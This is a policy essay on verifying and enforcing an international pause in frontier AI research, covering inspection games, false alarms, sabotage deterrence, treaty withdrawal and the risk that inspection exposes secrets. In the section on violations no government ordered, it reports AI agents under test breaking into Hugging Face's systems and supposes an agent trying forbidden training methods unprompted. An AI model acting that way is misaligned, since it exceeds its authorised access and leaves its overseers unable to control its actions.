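Nuclear inspectors also work against a deadline. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes models in which inspectors try to find a violation as early as possible from models in which they must find it within a critical time. The International Atomic Energy Agency bases its critical times on how long it takes to turn each material into parts for a bomb. They range from seven days for plutonium metal to one year for low-enriched uranium. These times depend on the material, so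 they don't shrink as a treaty gets older, and inspectors can keep to a fixed schedule. In Gan's model, the deadline gets shorter as a pause goes on, so a system that takes ten months to find a secret advance is fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later.

### When cooperation stops being supportable

The response window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that date, no level of monitoring would both deter a secret advance and cost less than cooperation is worth. The table shows how the date changes with the price of monitoring and the time a country needs to restart its programme after a finding. All figures are for a planned pause of 36 months.

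| Price of monitoring | Immediate restart | One month to restart | Two months to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never supportable | Never supportable | Never supportable |

At the baseline price, each month of delay in restarting ends cooperation about four months earlier, because the window shrinks by only about a quarter of a month each month and a one-month delay uses up as much of it as four months of shrinking. A government that needs two months to reassemble its research teams therefore loses about eight months of the agreement. At half the price and with no delay, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up, so the game no longer applies.

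These dates matter because a short pause leaves much of the danger. In the scenario behind Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A mutual pause of 12 months with continued safety research lowers it to 27 per cent, 24 months to 7 per cent and 36 months to 2.3 per cent. An agreement that became unworkable at month 18.9 would miss part of the benefit of the longer pauses. The figures assume that the first country to reach the final milestone ends the danger from the other's programme. If it doesn't, the probability of catastrophe is still 79 per cent after a 24-month pause.

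The growth rate of compute is one of the inputs that most affect when cooperation ends. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Gan's six-month baseline amounts to a fourfold increase each year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew at about that rate in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Six months is therefore a reasonable doubling time for a leading company but probably too short for a whole country, and slower growth would make the agreement last longer.

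If the parties stopped adding chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the agreement would no longer have this kind of expiry date. A freeze would also address the danger of what the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder", unused computing power that builds up during a pause and could cause very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. But a freeze would also deprive ordinary customers of new capacity, which would make it harder to win support for than a limit on research.

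### If the countries are closely matched

A follower that depends mostly on the leader's ideas slows down as it catches up, but one that does more of its own research doesn't slow down in the same way. It also benefits more from additional chips. Gan varies how much the follower depends on the leader's ideas while keeping the follower six months behind.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch up at the start (months) | Last date at which cooperation is supportable |
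|---|---|---|
| 81% (baseline) | 12.0 | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 | Month 2.5 |
| None, with half the leader's compute | 6.0 | Never |
| None, with the same compute as the leader | 4.4 | Never |

If the follower has as much compute as the leader, deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the baseline. The agreement cannot start at the baseline price, but it could at least start at half that price, where a window of 3.4 months is enough.

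Between countries with equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. If being ahead by any amount is decisive, there is no time to respond and monitoring cannot deter anyone. Gan therefore asks how large a lead, in months of full-speed progress, a cheater would need to win. If six months is enough, cooperation is never sustainable. If it takes nine months, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it takes 12, until month 12.4. That last date would be month 14.8 if compute tripled each year instead of quadrupling.

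The follower gains less by cooperating and more by cheating if the leader would end up with more than half of the control, both under the agreement and in a race. If the leader's share is 55 per cent instead of half, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8. At 60 per cent, it moves to month 2.9. A larger lead in capability gives the leader more time to respond, but if it also brings a larger share of control, it gives the follower more reason to cheat. Gan treats the two effects separately and does not estimate which is stronger.

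The leader could cheat as well. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader, however long the pause has lasted. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, it becomes the shorter of the two response windows, and cooperation ends at month 12.4.

Better security at the leader's laboratories would lengthen the follower's catch-up time. Halving the rate of diffusion would add 2.9 months, while cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter would add 1.5. This suggests that protecting algorithms and model weights could do as much for an agreement as restricting chip exports, though Gan does not model what either would cost. However, a follower's inspectors might learn some of the methods that the leader is trying to protect.

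### Adding safety research to the agreement

Gan's baseline assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. An agreement could require the follower to match the leader's safety research for as long as both comply. In his simulation of a 36-month pause, this requirement lowers the probability of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent.

The agreement game instead assumes a 10 per cent risk when both countries comply. Gan applies the same proportional cut, lowering the risk to 6.8 per cent. The payoff from mutual compliance rises from 2.5 to 2.6, while the payoffs from cheating and racing stay the same, so a secret advance becomes less tempting and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring. The shortest workable response window falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. This improvement would disappear if checking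 the safety research raised the price of monitoring by more than 27 per cent.

The size of the effect is only illustrative, because Gan applies a percentage from a simulation to a number he chose. The direction is more reliable. Anything that makes joint compliance more valuable without helping a cheater makes the agreement easier to enforce.

Inspectors would still have to tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes a way around this for American companies. Each would have to devote a minimum share of its compute to safety research, starting at perhaps 5 per cent, and publish the code and results, apart from exceptions approved in advance. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the work was public, which is easier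 than judging its purpose. However, companies might keep their best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety research less useful. Between rival countries, publishing valuable methods would also speed up their diffusion and so shorten the response window.

### How far to trust the dates

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a working paper by one economist, Gan. He describes its dates as boundaries that hold for the inputs he chose, so they are not forecasts. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of its output.

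The dates depend heavily on the assumed value of strategic control, which is four times the value of survival. If it were twice the value of survival, cheating would be no better than complying, and no monitoring would be needed. If it were eight times, the minimum chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating would rise to 50 per cent, and cooperation would end at about month 11.

The risks of catastrophe matter just as much. The agreement game uses milder risks than the scenario that supplies the rest of the model. With the scenario's risks, monitoring deters nobody at first because the leader is reluctant to restart. Cooperation is supportable only from month 6.1, after safety research has made a race less deadly, until month 10.4. If unrestrained development carries a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, cooperation is worth so much less that the agreement fails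 after month 0.1. Doubling the length of the path to advanced AI to 36 months makes little difference to the main result, moving the end date only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

Gan probably sets the price of monitoring too high, if that price covers only money. Even the minimum level costs each country 0.86, more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing advanced AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's Plan A, report that the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. If the minimum level of monitoring cost 1 per cent of what development costs, the two countries could afford six findings a month, about 190 times what they need at the start. The participation bound would then hardly matter. Monitoring would instead be limited by whether inspectors could find a secret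 programme quickly enough, however much the countries spent. That is doubtful while much of the verification technology is unfinished. Monitoring also exposes secrets, a drawback that Gan leaves out and that is not measured in money.

Gan also supposes that a cheating follower runs its whole normal programme in secret, and that the chance of discovery is the same whatever the programme's size. In practice, a larger programme would move faster but be easier to find. His formula for a follower that relies only on its own research implies that a secret programme starting six months behind would catch up in about 11 months with a tenth of the leader's compute, and in about 24 months with a hundredth. Monitoring could deter the smaller programme with a 1.6 per cent chance of discovery each month, compared with 3.4 per cent for the larger one. This helps inspectors, because the programmes they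 are least likely to notice also take the longest to catch up.

Some of Gan's simplifications make deterrence look easier than it would be. In his game every finding is true, whereas real inspectors would raise false alarms. He also leaves out impatience and the chance of a catastrophe before the end of the round. Either would make a late discovery matter less to the cheat, so inspectors would have to find cheating sooner. On the other hand, the game covers only one round, so it leaves out the deterrent effect of regular renewal.

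Avenhaus separates models that give practical advice, such as how many tickets to check, from conceptual models that explain the nature of a problem. He puts his arms-control model in the conceptual group, and Gan's belongs there too. Practical use is uncommon even for older inspection games. Avenhaus and Krieger write that some give concrete advice, but that they know of no real application for others. Negotiators could still use Gan's inequalities to see which facts they need. Governments can study the length of the response window and the time needed to restart, but each would have to judge the value of control for itself.

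The meaning of the dates depends most on the assumption that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. The cheating follower in Gan's simulation still loses the race to the final milestone, so the deadline at month 18.9 applies only if a country can exploit a temporary lead before losing it, for example by using a more capable system to disable its rival's computers. If it cannot, this follower gains nothing lasting by cheating, and the leader could safely keep to a longer pause.

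## What happens after a suspected violation

In January 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, published "After Detection—What?" Arms control experts were then concentrating on how to detect violations, but Iklé argued that detection deters nobody unless a response follows. Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé expected a government tempted to cheat to consider whether it could discourage, evade or absorb the response.

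With Gan's payoffs, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of timely detection reaches 32 per cent, but only if the other country is certain to respond. If it responded to only half of the violations it detected, the chance of timely detection would have to reach 64 per cent. If it responded to less than about a third, even perfect inspection would not deter cheating.

Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, considered what a country caught violating an agreement might face: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the position that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. He doubted that restoration was enough, because a violator who risked only that would gain if undetected and break even if caught.

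Gan's model is less pessimistic, because a caught cheat loses the benefits of the agreement even if the response only restores the race. Harsher penalties would lower the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. If a caught cheat got 0 instead of the race payoff of 1.0, a 22 per cent chance of timely detection would be enough. Iklé also thought harsher penalties would deter better, but the injured country would have to accept heavier military spending and a more dangerous competition to impose them.

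### When an alarm is false

Real inspectors, unlike those in Gan's game, would sometimes misread a power record or believe a mistaken informant. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival has a 5 per cent chance of cheating in any given year, and that monitoring raises an alarm in 32 per cent of the years in which it cheats and 5 per cent of the years in which it complies. In 10,000 such years, the rival would cheat in 500 and comply in 9,500, producing 160 true alarms and 475 false ones. Only about one alarm in four would be true.

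At these rates, two countries that both complied throughout a three-year pause would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. If every alarm automatically led to a restart, the agreement would have the same chance of collapsing without a violation by either country.

A government could wait until it was surer before restarting, but how sure it needs to be depends on its payoffs. With Gan's numbers, restarting against a rival that is cheating yields 1.0 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.4. Restarting against a compliant rival turns a mutual pause into a race, a loss of 1.5. Restarting is therefore better only if the government is at least 79 per cent sure that its rival is cheating. A government that feared domination more, and valued being left behind at −10 instead of 0.6, would restart at 12 per cent. After a single alarm, the chance that the rival is cheating is one in four. The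 first government would therefore wait, and might lose everything if the rival was cheating. The second would restart, and three times in four it would start a race with a compliant rival.

Nuclear planners faced a similar dilemma. In a passage reprinted on the blog Isegoria, the writer observes that a force able to react within fifteen minutes may deter well, but poses "an awful choice" when a warning is uncertain. Missiles that can survive an attack ease the pressure, because their owner does not have to fire on a warning. The equivalent for AI would be to protect military networks and power grids well enough that a country could survive being a few months behind a rival. Its government could then investigate a suspected violation before acting.

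Investigation can change the odds a great deal. The table continues the illustrative example.

| Evidence | Chance that the rival is cheating |
|---|---|
| None yet | 5% |
| One alarm | 25% |
| An alarm, then an inspection that finds nothing | 3% |
| Alarms from two independent sources with the same error rates | 68% |
| An alarm, then an inspection that confirms it | 86% |

The inspection in these rows finds 90 per cent of real violations and wrongly reports a violation in 5 per cent of innocent cases. Only a confirmed alarm would pass the 79 per cent mark.

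A second source helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's, which they are not when two analysts misread the same power record. Waiting for two routine sources to agree would also miss most violations, because both would raise an alarm in only about 10 per cent of real cases. An inspection prompted by the first alarm does better because inspectors know where to look. It would still miss a tenth of the violations that had set off an alarm, so the original monitoring would need to detect 35 per cent of violations instead of 32 per cent to deter cheating as well as before.

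The inspection must also happen quickly, because the response window is limited. MIRI says in a post about countries outside its draft agreement that the draft lets a party with credible concerns demand a challenge inspection, to take place within 24 hours. Earlier treaties set up permanent bodies to discuss such concerns. Roberts mentions the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union created in 1972 to consider questions about compliance with their strategic arms agreements. Such a body lets a government explain an odd reading before its rival publicly accuses it. But a guilty government can also use the discussions to delay, so each inquiry would need a deadline.

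Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if inspectors cannot establish that chips are free of prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must verify that they stay off. This rule is useful because nobody has to prove guilt first. If the suspicion is mistaken, the accused country loses some computing time and the pause continues. But the rule works only for chips whose location inspectors already know.

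### Violations that no government ordered

A government may correctly detect forbidden research in another country but be wrong about who ordered it. Companies do most frontier AI work, and one of them might break a limit that its government meant to keep. Roberts describes a similar problem in chemical and biological arms control, where banned work might take place in private facilities. An AI agent asked to make a program more efficient might also start testing forbidden training algorithms without anyone telling it to. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so governments cannot assume that a person ordered everything a laboratory's agents do.

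An accidental violation is as dangerous to the other country as a deliberate one, because a better training algorithm is just as useful if an agent found it by accident. The government responsible would have to stop the work, open the records to inspectors and destroy any improved models. Researchers cannot forget a method, though, so the country might also have to disclose it to its rival. Disclosure would cancel the advantage but bring both countries closer to the capability they had agreed not to pursue.

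Intent matters more for the penalty. If a government caught cheating could blame a company, undo the work and return to the agreement without any loss, its payoff from cheating would be 3.2 if it succeeded and 2.5 if it failed. Cheating would then never be worse than complying, so even violations that look accidental need some penalty.

The size of that penalty depends on how good the monitoring is. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation in time, a penalty of about 0.08 on Gan's scale is enough to deter it. At 50 per cent the penalty has to be 0.7, and at 32 per cent 1.5, the same as losing the agreement altogether. Parties with good monitoring can therefore be lenient about accidents, while those with weak monitoring must either punish an accident as severely as a deliberate violation or let cheats use accidents as an excuse.

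A government's response to a suspected violation gives some indication of its intent. If it had not known about the work, it would have reason to admit inspectors and punish the company, although a guilty government might also punish a company to protect itself. If ignorance were a complete defence, governments would have a reason not to monitor their own laboratories. An agreement could encourage monitoring by setting a lighter penalty for violations that a government reports before inspectors find them.

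### Restarting one's own research

A government can restart its own programme without persuading allies or sharing secret evidence. Gan calls this response credible when the strategic control the government would regain outweighs the extra cost and danger of a race.

In Gan's example, a country that restarts gets back half of a prize worth 4 and has a 60 per cent chance of surviving to enjoy it, an expected gain of 1.2. It also spends 0.6 more than it would by waiting and raises the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 40 per cent. Gan values survival itself at 1, so the added risk is a loss of 0.2. The extra spending and added risk total 0.8, which is less than the gain of 1.2, so restarting is worthwhile.

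The margin is small. A government that valued survival at more than 3 would keep waiting if every other number stayed the same. A government that put the danger of a race at 80 per cent, as in the scenario behind Gan's model, would also keep waiting, because the control it could expect to recover would be worth only 0.4. The more a government fears a race, the more it has to gain from a pause, but that fear also makes its threat to answer cheating with a race harder to believe.

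Governments may not reason as Gan's formulas assume. MIRI thinks that countries with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race if they are unsure that they can stop a prohibited project. Iklé feared the opposite, that an injured country might let a violation pass to protect other policies that seemed more important. A potential cheat would have to allow for both reactions, and this uncertainty provides some deterrence even when a calm calculation favours waiting.

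Gan's compliant country can only race or wait. A real government could prepare a smaller response, such as resuming research only until it matched the progress inspectors had confirmed, then stopping again. This would carry less risk than an open-ended race, so the threat to do it would be easier to believe, but the two sides would have to agree on how far the cheating country had got.

### Sanctions and denied chips

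Iklé thought economic and political sanctions would work better against cautious violators than adventurous ones, and that governments would have trouble keeping them in place. Roberts adds that countries not threatened by a violation may prefer to dispute the evidence rather than bear the burden of punishing the violator. By 2001, he writes, many American allies regarded the United States as unreliable in handling evidence of violations. Such distrust would matter for AI chips, because the United States would need help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to cut off a rival's supply.

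Denying chips to a country that cheats also works slowly, because the country keeps the chips it has. Gan models limits on hardware by halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. An embargo that began only after a violation was discovered would gain even less time. It would be more effective in a contest that lasted years, because AI chips become obsolete and the country could not replace them.

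The threat of a chip embargo is also lopsided, because American companies design most AI chips and China cannot impose a comparable penalty on the United States. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so an embargo would take little more away. An agreement that gave China access to chips in monitored facilities would create a benefit that the United States could later withdraw.

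A faster method would be to build the penalty into the chips. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation as a possible safeguard. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can stop its use by withholding them. Switching off a data centre is immediate and reversible, so doing it by mistake would cause less harm than a mistaken restart or attack. But each government would give its rival a way to shut down useful services in an unrelated dispute. Finke assumes for his own recommendations that no such system exists.

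### Sabotage

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang (2025) expect rivals to respond more forcefully. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states answer any aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power strikes first because the other could still retaliate.

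The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* gives much the same reason as Katzke and Futerman: superintelligence endangers a state's rivals whether the state keeps control of it or loses it. The newsletter adds that the threat of sabotage, such as a cyberattack, might be enough to prevent the project.

Sabotage avoids the main weakness of restarting, because a successful attack removes a dangerous project instead of adding another. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of restoring the pause and otherwise achieves nothing. With Gan's payoffs, the expected value of attacking is 1.55 before subtracting the harm from retaliation, compared with 1.0 for restarting and 0.6 for waiting. A government that considered a race too deadly to join could still credibly threaten sabotage. The harm from retaliation is hard to estimate because the target would be a nuclear power.

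According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, critics at MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy have objected that states may not be able to see a rival's progress, that the line a project must not cross is unclear, that sabotage could escalate, and that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak.

Poor observation is an especially serious problem for automated research, because an attacker cannot disable a small data centre it has not found, and copies of a model or algorithm can survive the loss of any building. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an unmistakable attack, preventive sabotage has to come before the harm it is meant to prevent, on evidence that may be ambiguous. In the illustrative example, three out of four attacks launched after a single alarm would hit a country that had complied with the agreement.

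Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They may well be right about how states would behave, but the threat of such a reaction is a stable deterrent only if each side knows what would provoke an attack and can show that it has not done it. An agreement with defined limits and inspections would help with both.

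MIRI's draft keeps sabotage as a last resort. Against any country moving towards superintelligence, the coalition would start with sanctions, then use cyber operations, and finally seize or disable hardware. MIRI draws its comparisons from North Korea and Iran, which are far weaker than the coalition it imagines. The same measures would be much riskier between the United States and China, whose cooperation the coalition depends on.

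### Leaving the agreement

A government that suspects cheating but cannot prove it may prefer to leave the agreement. The START treaty of 1991, which reduced American and Soviet nuclear forces, let either party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Under a similar clause in an AI agreement, a rival's suspected secret advance could plausibly count as such an event.

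Finke compares START with other arms control and environmental agreements. None specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They deal mainly with how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied party can leave.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least about 14 years | Two years, with no reason required |
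| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Three months |
| START (1991) | 15 years, renewable | Six months |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | Three months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | Twelve months |
| Finke's proposal for AI | Five years, with a possible two more | Four months |
| MIRI's draft for AI | Until development is safe | Twelve months |

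Finke bases his four-month figure on how quickly a data centre can be built. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the signatories could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead.

This reasoning does not apply to a country whose partner is cheating. Under Gan's assumptions, the response window shrinks to 5.7 months two years into a pause. If the victim had to give six months' notice, as under START, it could not restart until after the cheater had overtaken it. An agreement would therefore need a right, separate from ordinary withdrawal, to suspend the limits more quickly after a confirmed violation. Requiring confirmation would make it harder for a government to invent a violation as an excuse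 to leave.

MIRI's terms are much stricter. A departing country would have to spend its twelve months' notice helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards if it raced to build superintelligence. A country that leaves because it feels threatened seems unlikely to dismantle its own data centres first, and a great power might refuse to sign on those terms.

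Negotiators could also leave out any right to withdraw. Finke would prefer this if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. But Finke expects mainly reputation to hold the great powers to an AI agreement, and he warns that a signatory with too little freedom is more likely to break the rules. Open withdrawal is less dangerous than secret cheating because it gives the other side warning. It is also less tempting, because a country that leaves openly can expect nothing better than a race.

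### When the limits end

Notice of withdrawal gives the other side little protection if the departing country can break the limits before the notice period ends. The danger grows with the length of the pause because chips keep accumulating. If compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, the leader could cover Gan's 18-month path to advanced AI in 3.6 months after a three-year pause, and in about one month after a five-year pause. In either case, a leader that broke the limits on the day it gave Finke's four months' notice could reach advanced AI before its withdrawal took effect, so inspections would have to continue throughout the notice period.

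These times assume that only computing power and the quality of the AI limit the speed of research. Real experiments and training runs would probably take longer. Even so, both sides would have reason to expect a much faster race than the one they had stopped, and to fear starting it a few weeks late.

A fixed end date adds to the pressure. Finke notes that developers who expect no renewal could use the time before expiry to prepare to accelerate development rapidly. Companies could also concentrate their lobbying on the renewal decision. In his proposal, a new organisation would spend the first five years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party that wanted to race could therefore refuse every condition and extension until the agreement ended.

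Raising the limit on training in steps, as Finke envisages, would be safer than removing it all at once, because inspectors could check that both sides had stopped at each new limit before either went further. Scher and colleagues would also allow AI chip production up to a yearly cap, so that countries could replace old chips and expand modestly without building up enough to race as soon as they left. They are stricter about chip-making equipment, since a country could join the agreement, build its own chip industry and then withdraw. The agreement's governing council would have to approve any transfer of that equipment, after considering how likely the buyer was to leave.

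## What inspection reveals to a rival

Challenge visits, resident auditors and chip records all require one government to let another look inside its laboratories and data centres. A government that has kept every promise may still refuse, because a visitor who confirms its compliance also learns things that would be useful to a rival in a conflict. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider this the main obstacle to arms control. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often have kept the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to limit their weapons. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why they rarely do, because a state could remove that fear by admitting inspectors to its territory.

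### A minimum and a maximum for monitoring

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states bargain over a dispute, round after round. One may invest in new weapons, and the other may respond by attacking or by arming itself. They can avoid these costs with a deal in which the first state stays unarmed and the second makes concessions in return. Let τ be the chance that monitoring exposes an investment in weapons in any round. The first state has no reason to cheat if

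δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here k is the cost of investing, λ is the chance that the investment produces weapons in that round, and G is how much better off the cheating state is with the weapons than with the punishment for cheating. S is the most the other state can offer as a reward for complying, and δ is the weight both states give to the next round. The left-hand side is the expected loss of the reward, which the other state withdraws if either monitoring or the finished weapons reveal the cheating. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating. The inequality sets a minimum value for τ, and Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

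Coe and Vaynman's security requirement sets a maximum for τ, the level of monitoring. The more an inspecting state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race against the state it inspects. Above some value of τ, it would rather use that knowledge than keep the deal. If the minimum level of monitoring is higher than this maximum, no level suits both states. Their model leaves out spending on inspectors, which they consider negligible compared with the cost of arming, so the maximum comes only from exposed secrets.

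If inspection exposed no secrets, a deal would always be possible in this model, even over a decisive weapon that one side could build quickly and the other could answer only slowly. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would be in the same position as one that had refused the deal and armed openly, so its rival would lose nothing by signing. This reasoning may not apply to a pause in AI research. A government that has moved its researchers to other work responds more slowly than one that never stopped, so signing could leave it worse off even if it discovered cheating at once.

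### Iraq, the interwar navies and Soviet missiles

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup. The United States was helping his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without also learning about his security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

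Coe and Vaynman argue that, without this danger, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. This goes too far, because they also report that Iraq planned to resume its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have hindered that.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them in the yards. They reached no agreement on armies or aircraft. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so verifying a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want to let them in. Some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the Admiralty relied on other countries not knowing.

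The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem with intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could evade satellites. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but the US government later decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors would see too much. It then proposed access to a single production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. This approach led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

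The cases show that governments in very different settings worried about what inspection would reveal, although internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain than American and British ones. The cases are weaker evidence of how often this worry alone prevents a deal. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure reflects only their size, so it doesn't establish what caused them.

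### What inspectors of AI research could learn

Coe and Vaynman expect transparency and security to conflict most when the limited activity is small, fast, similar to civilian work and close to other secrets. Automated AI research meets all four conditions. A sensor in a missile factory can confirm compliance without revealing the missile's design, but in an AI laboratory, the code that would show whether a team has found a better training algorithm contains the algorithm.

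Code and experiment logs would let a rival copy methods, and model weights would give it the finished model without the cost of training. The locations of data centres would help an attacker choose targets. Satellites can already find the largest sites, so declaring those reveals little, but a list of smaller or military sites would be new information. Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even this work. Their best practices include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

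What inspectors learn can also weaken deterrence. With Gan's payoffs, a secret advance stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection, p, reaches 32 per cent. Suppose that the two countries inspect each other, and that a cheat can use what it learns this way to speed up its own research, while a country that keeps to the pause cannot. Let this knowledge add Lp to the cheat's payoff, so that stronger monitoring reveals more. Complying is then at least as good as cheating when

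p ≥ 0.7/(2.2 − L).

If L is 1, the required chance of detection rises to 58 per cent. If L is more than 1.5, cheating is worthwhile even when detection is certain, so adding more inspectors of the same kind cannot deter it.

### The copying accusations of September 2026

The United States already accuses Chinese companies of copying American models. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies allege that six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, have extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Some allegedly used a grey market of intermediaries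 to get around regional restrictions. The agencies believe that distillation greatly shortened the companies' development times, and that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide and said some American companies had distilled Chinese models. The two governments therefore disagree about both what happened and whether distillation is wrong.

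*China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, notes that the advisory gives more detail than earlier American accusations. But some of the details are hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

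The alleged copying required only answers from the models, not stolen code or weights. Inspectors who test a rival's models would also receive answers, and they might ask to read a model's step-by-step reasoning to check whether it is hiding its abilities. The agencies say Chinese companies have tried to extract such reasoning. A cap on the number of test questions would reduce the danger, since a few thousand answers are probably much less useful for training than the millions of exchanges described in the advisory.

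The dispute gives each side a reason to distrust the other's inspectors. American companies would fear more copying. China might see inspection as another way to hold it back, since its ministry accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power. Beijing has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The two governments still agreed later that month to keep talking about AI safety.

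### Learning how close a rival is

Information about a rival's capability can be dangerous even if nobody copies anything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If there is a disaster, everyone gets 0. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, winning depends more on capability and less on reducing safety.

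If every team knows every capability, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. A narrow lead therefore makes it take large risks. For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity, skill matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
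| Lower enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In both cases, the risk is lowest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, but developers who test their models know roughly what those models can do. Once each team knows its own capability, learning its rival's raises the risk in the first case and lowers it in the second.

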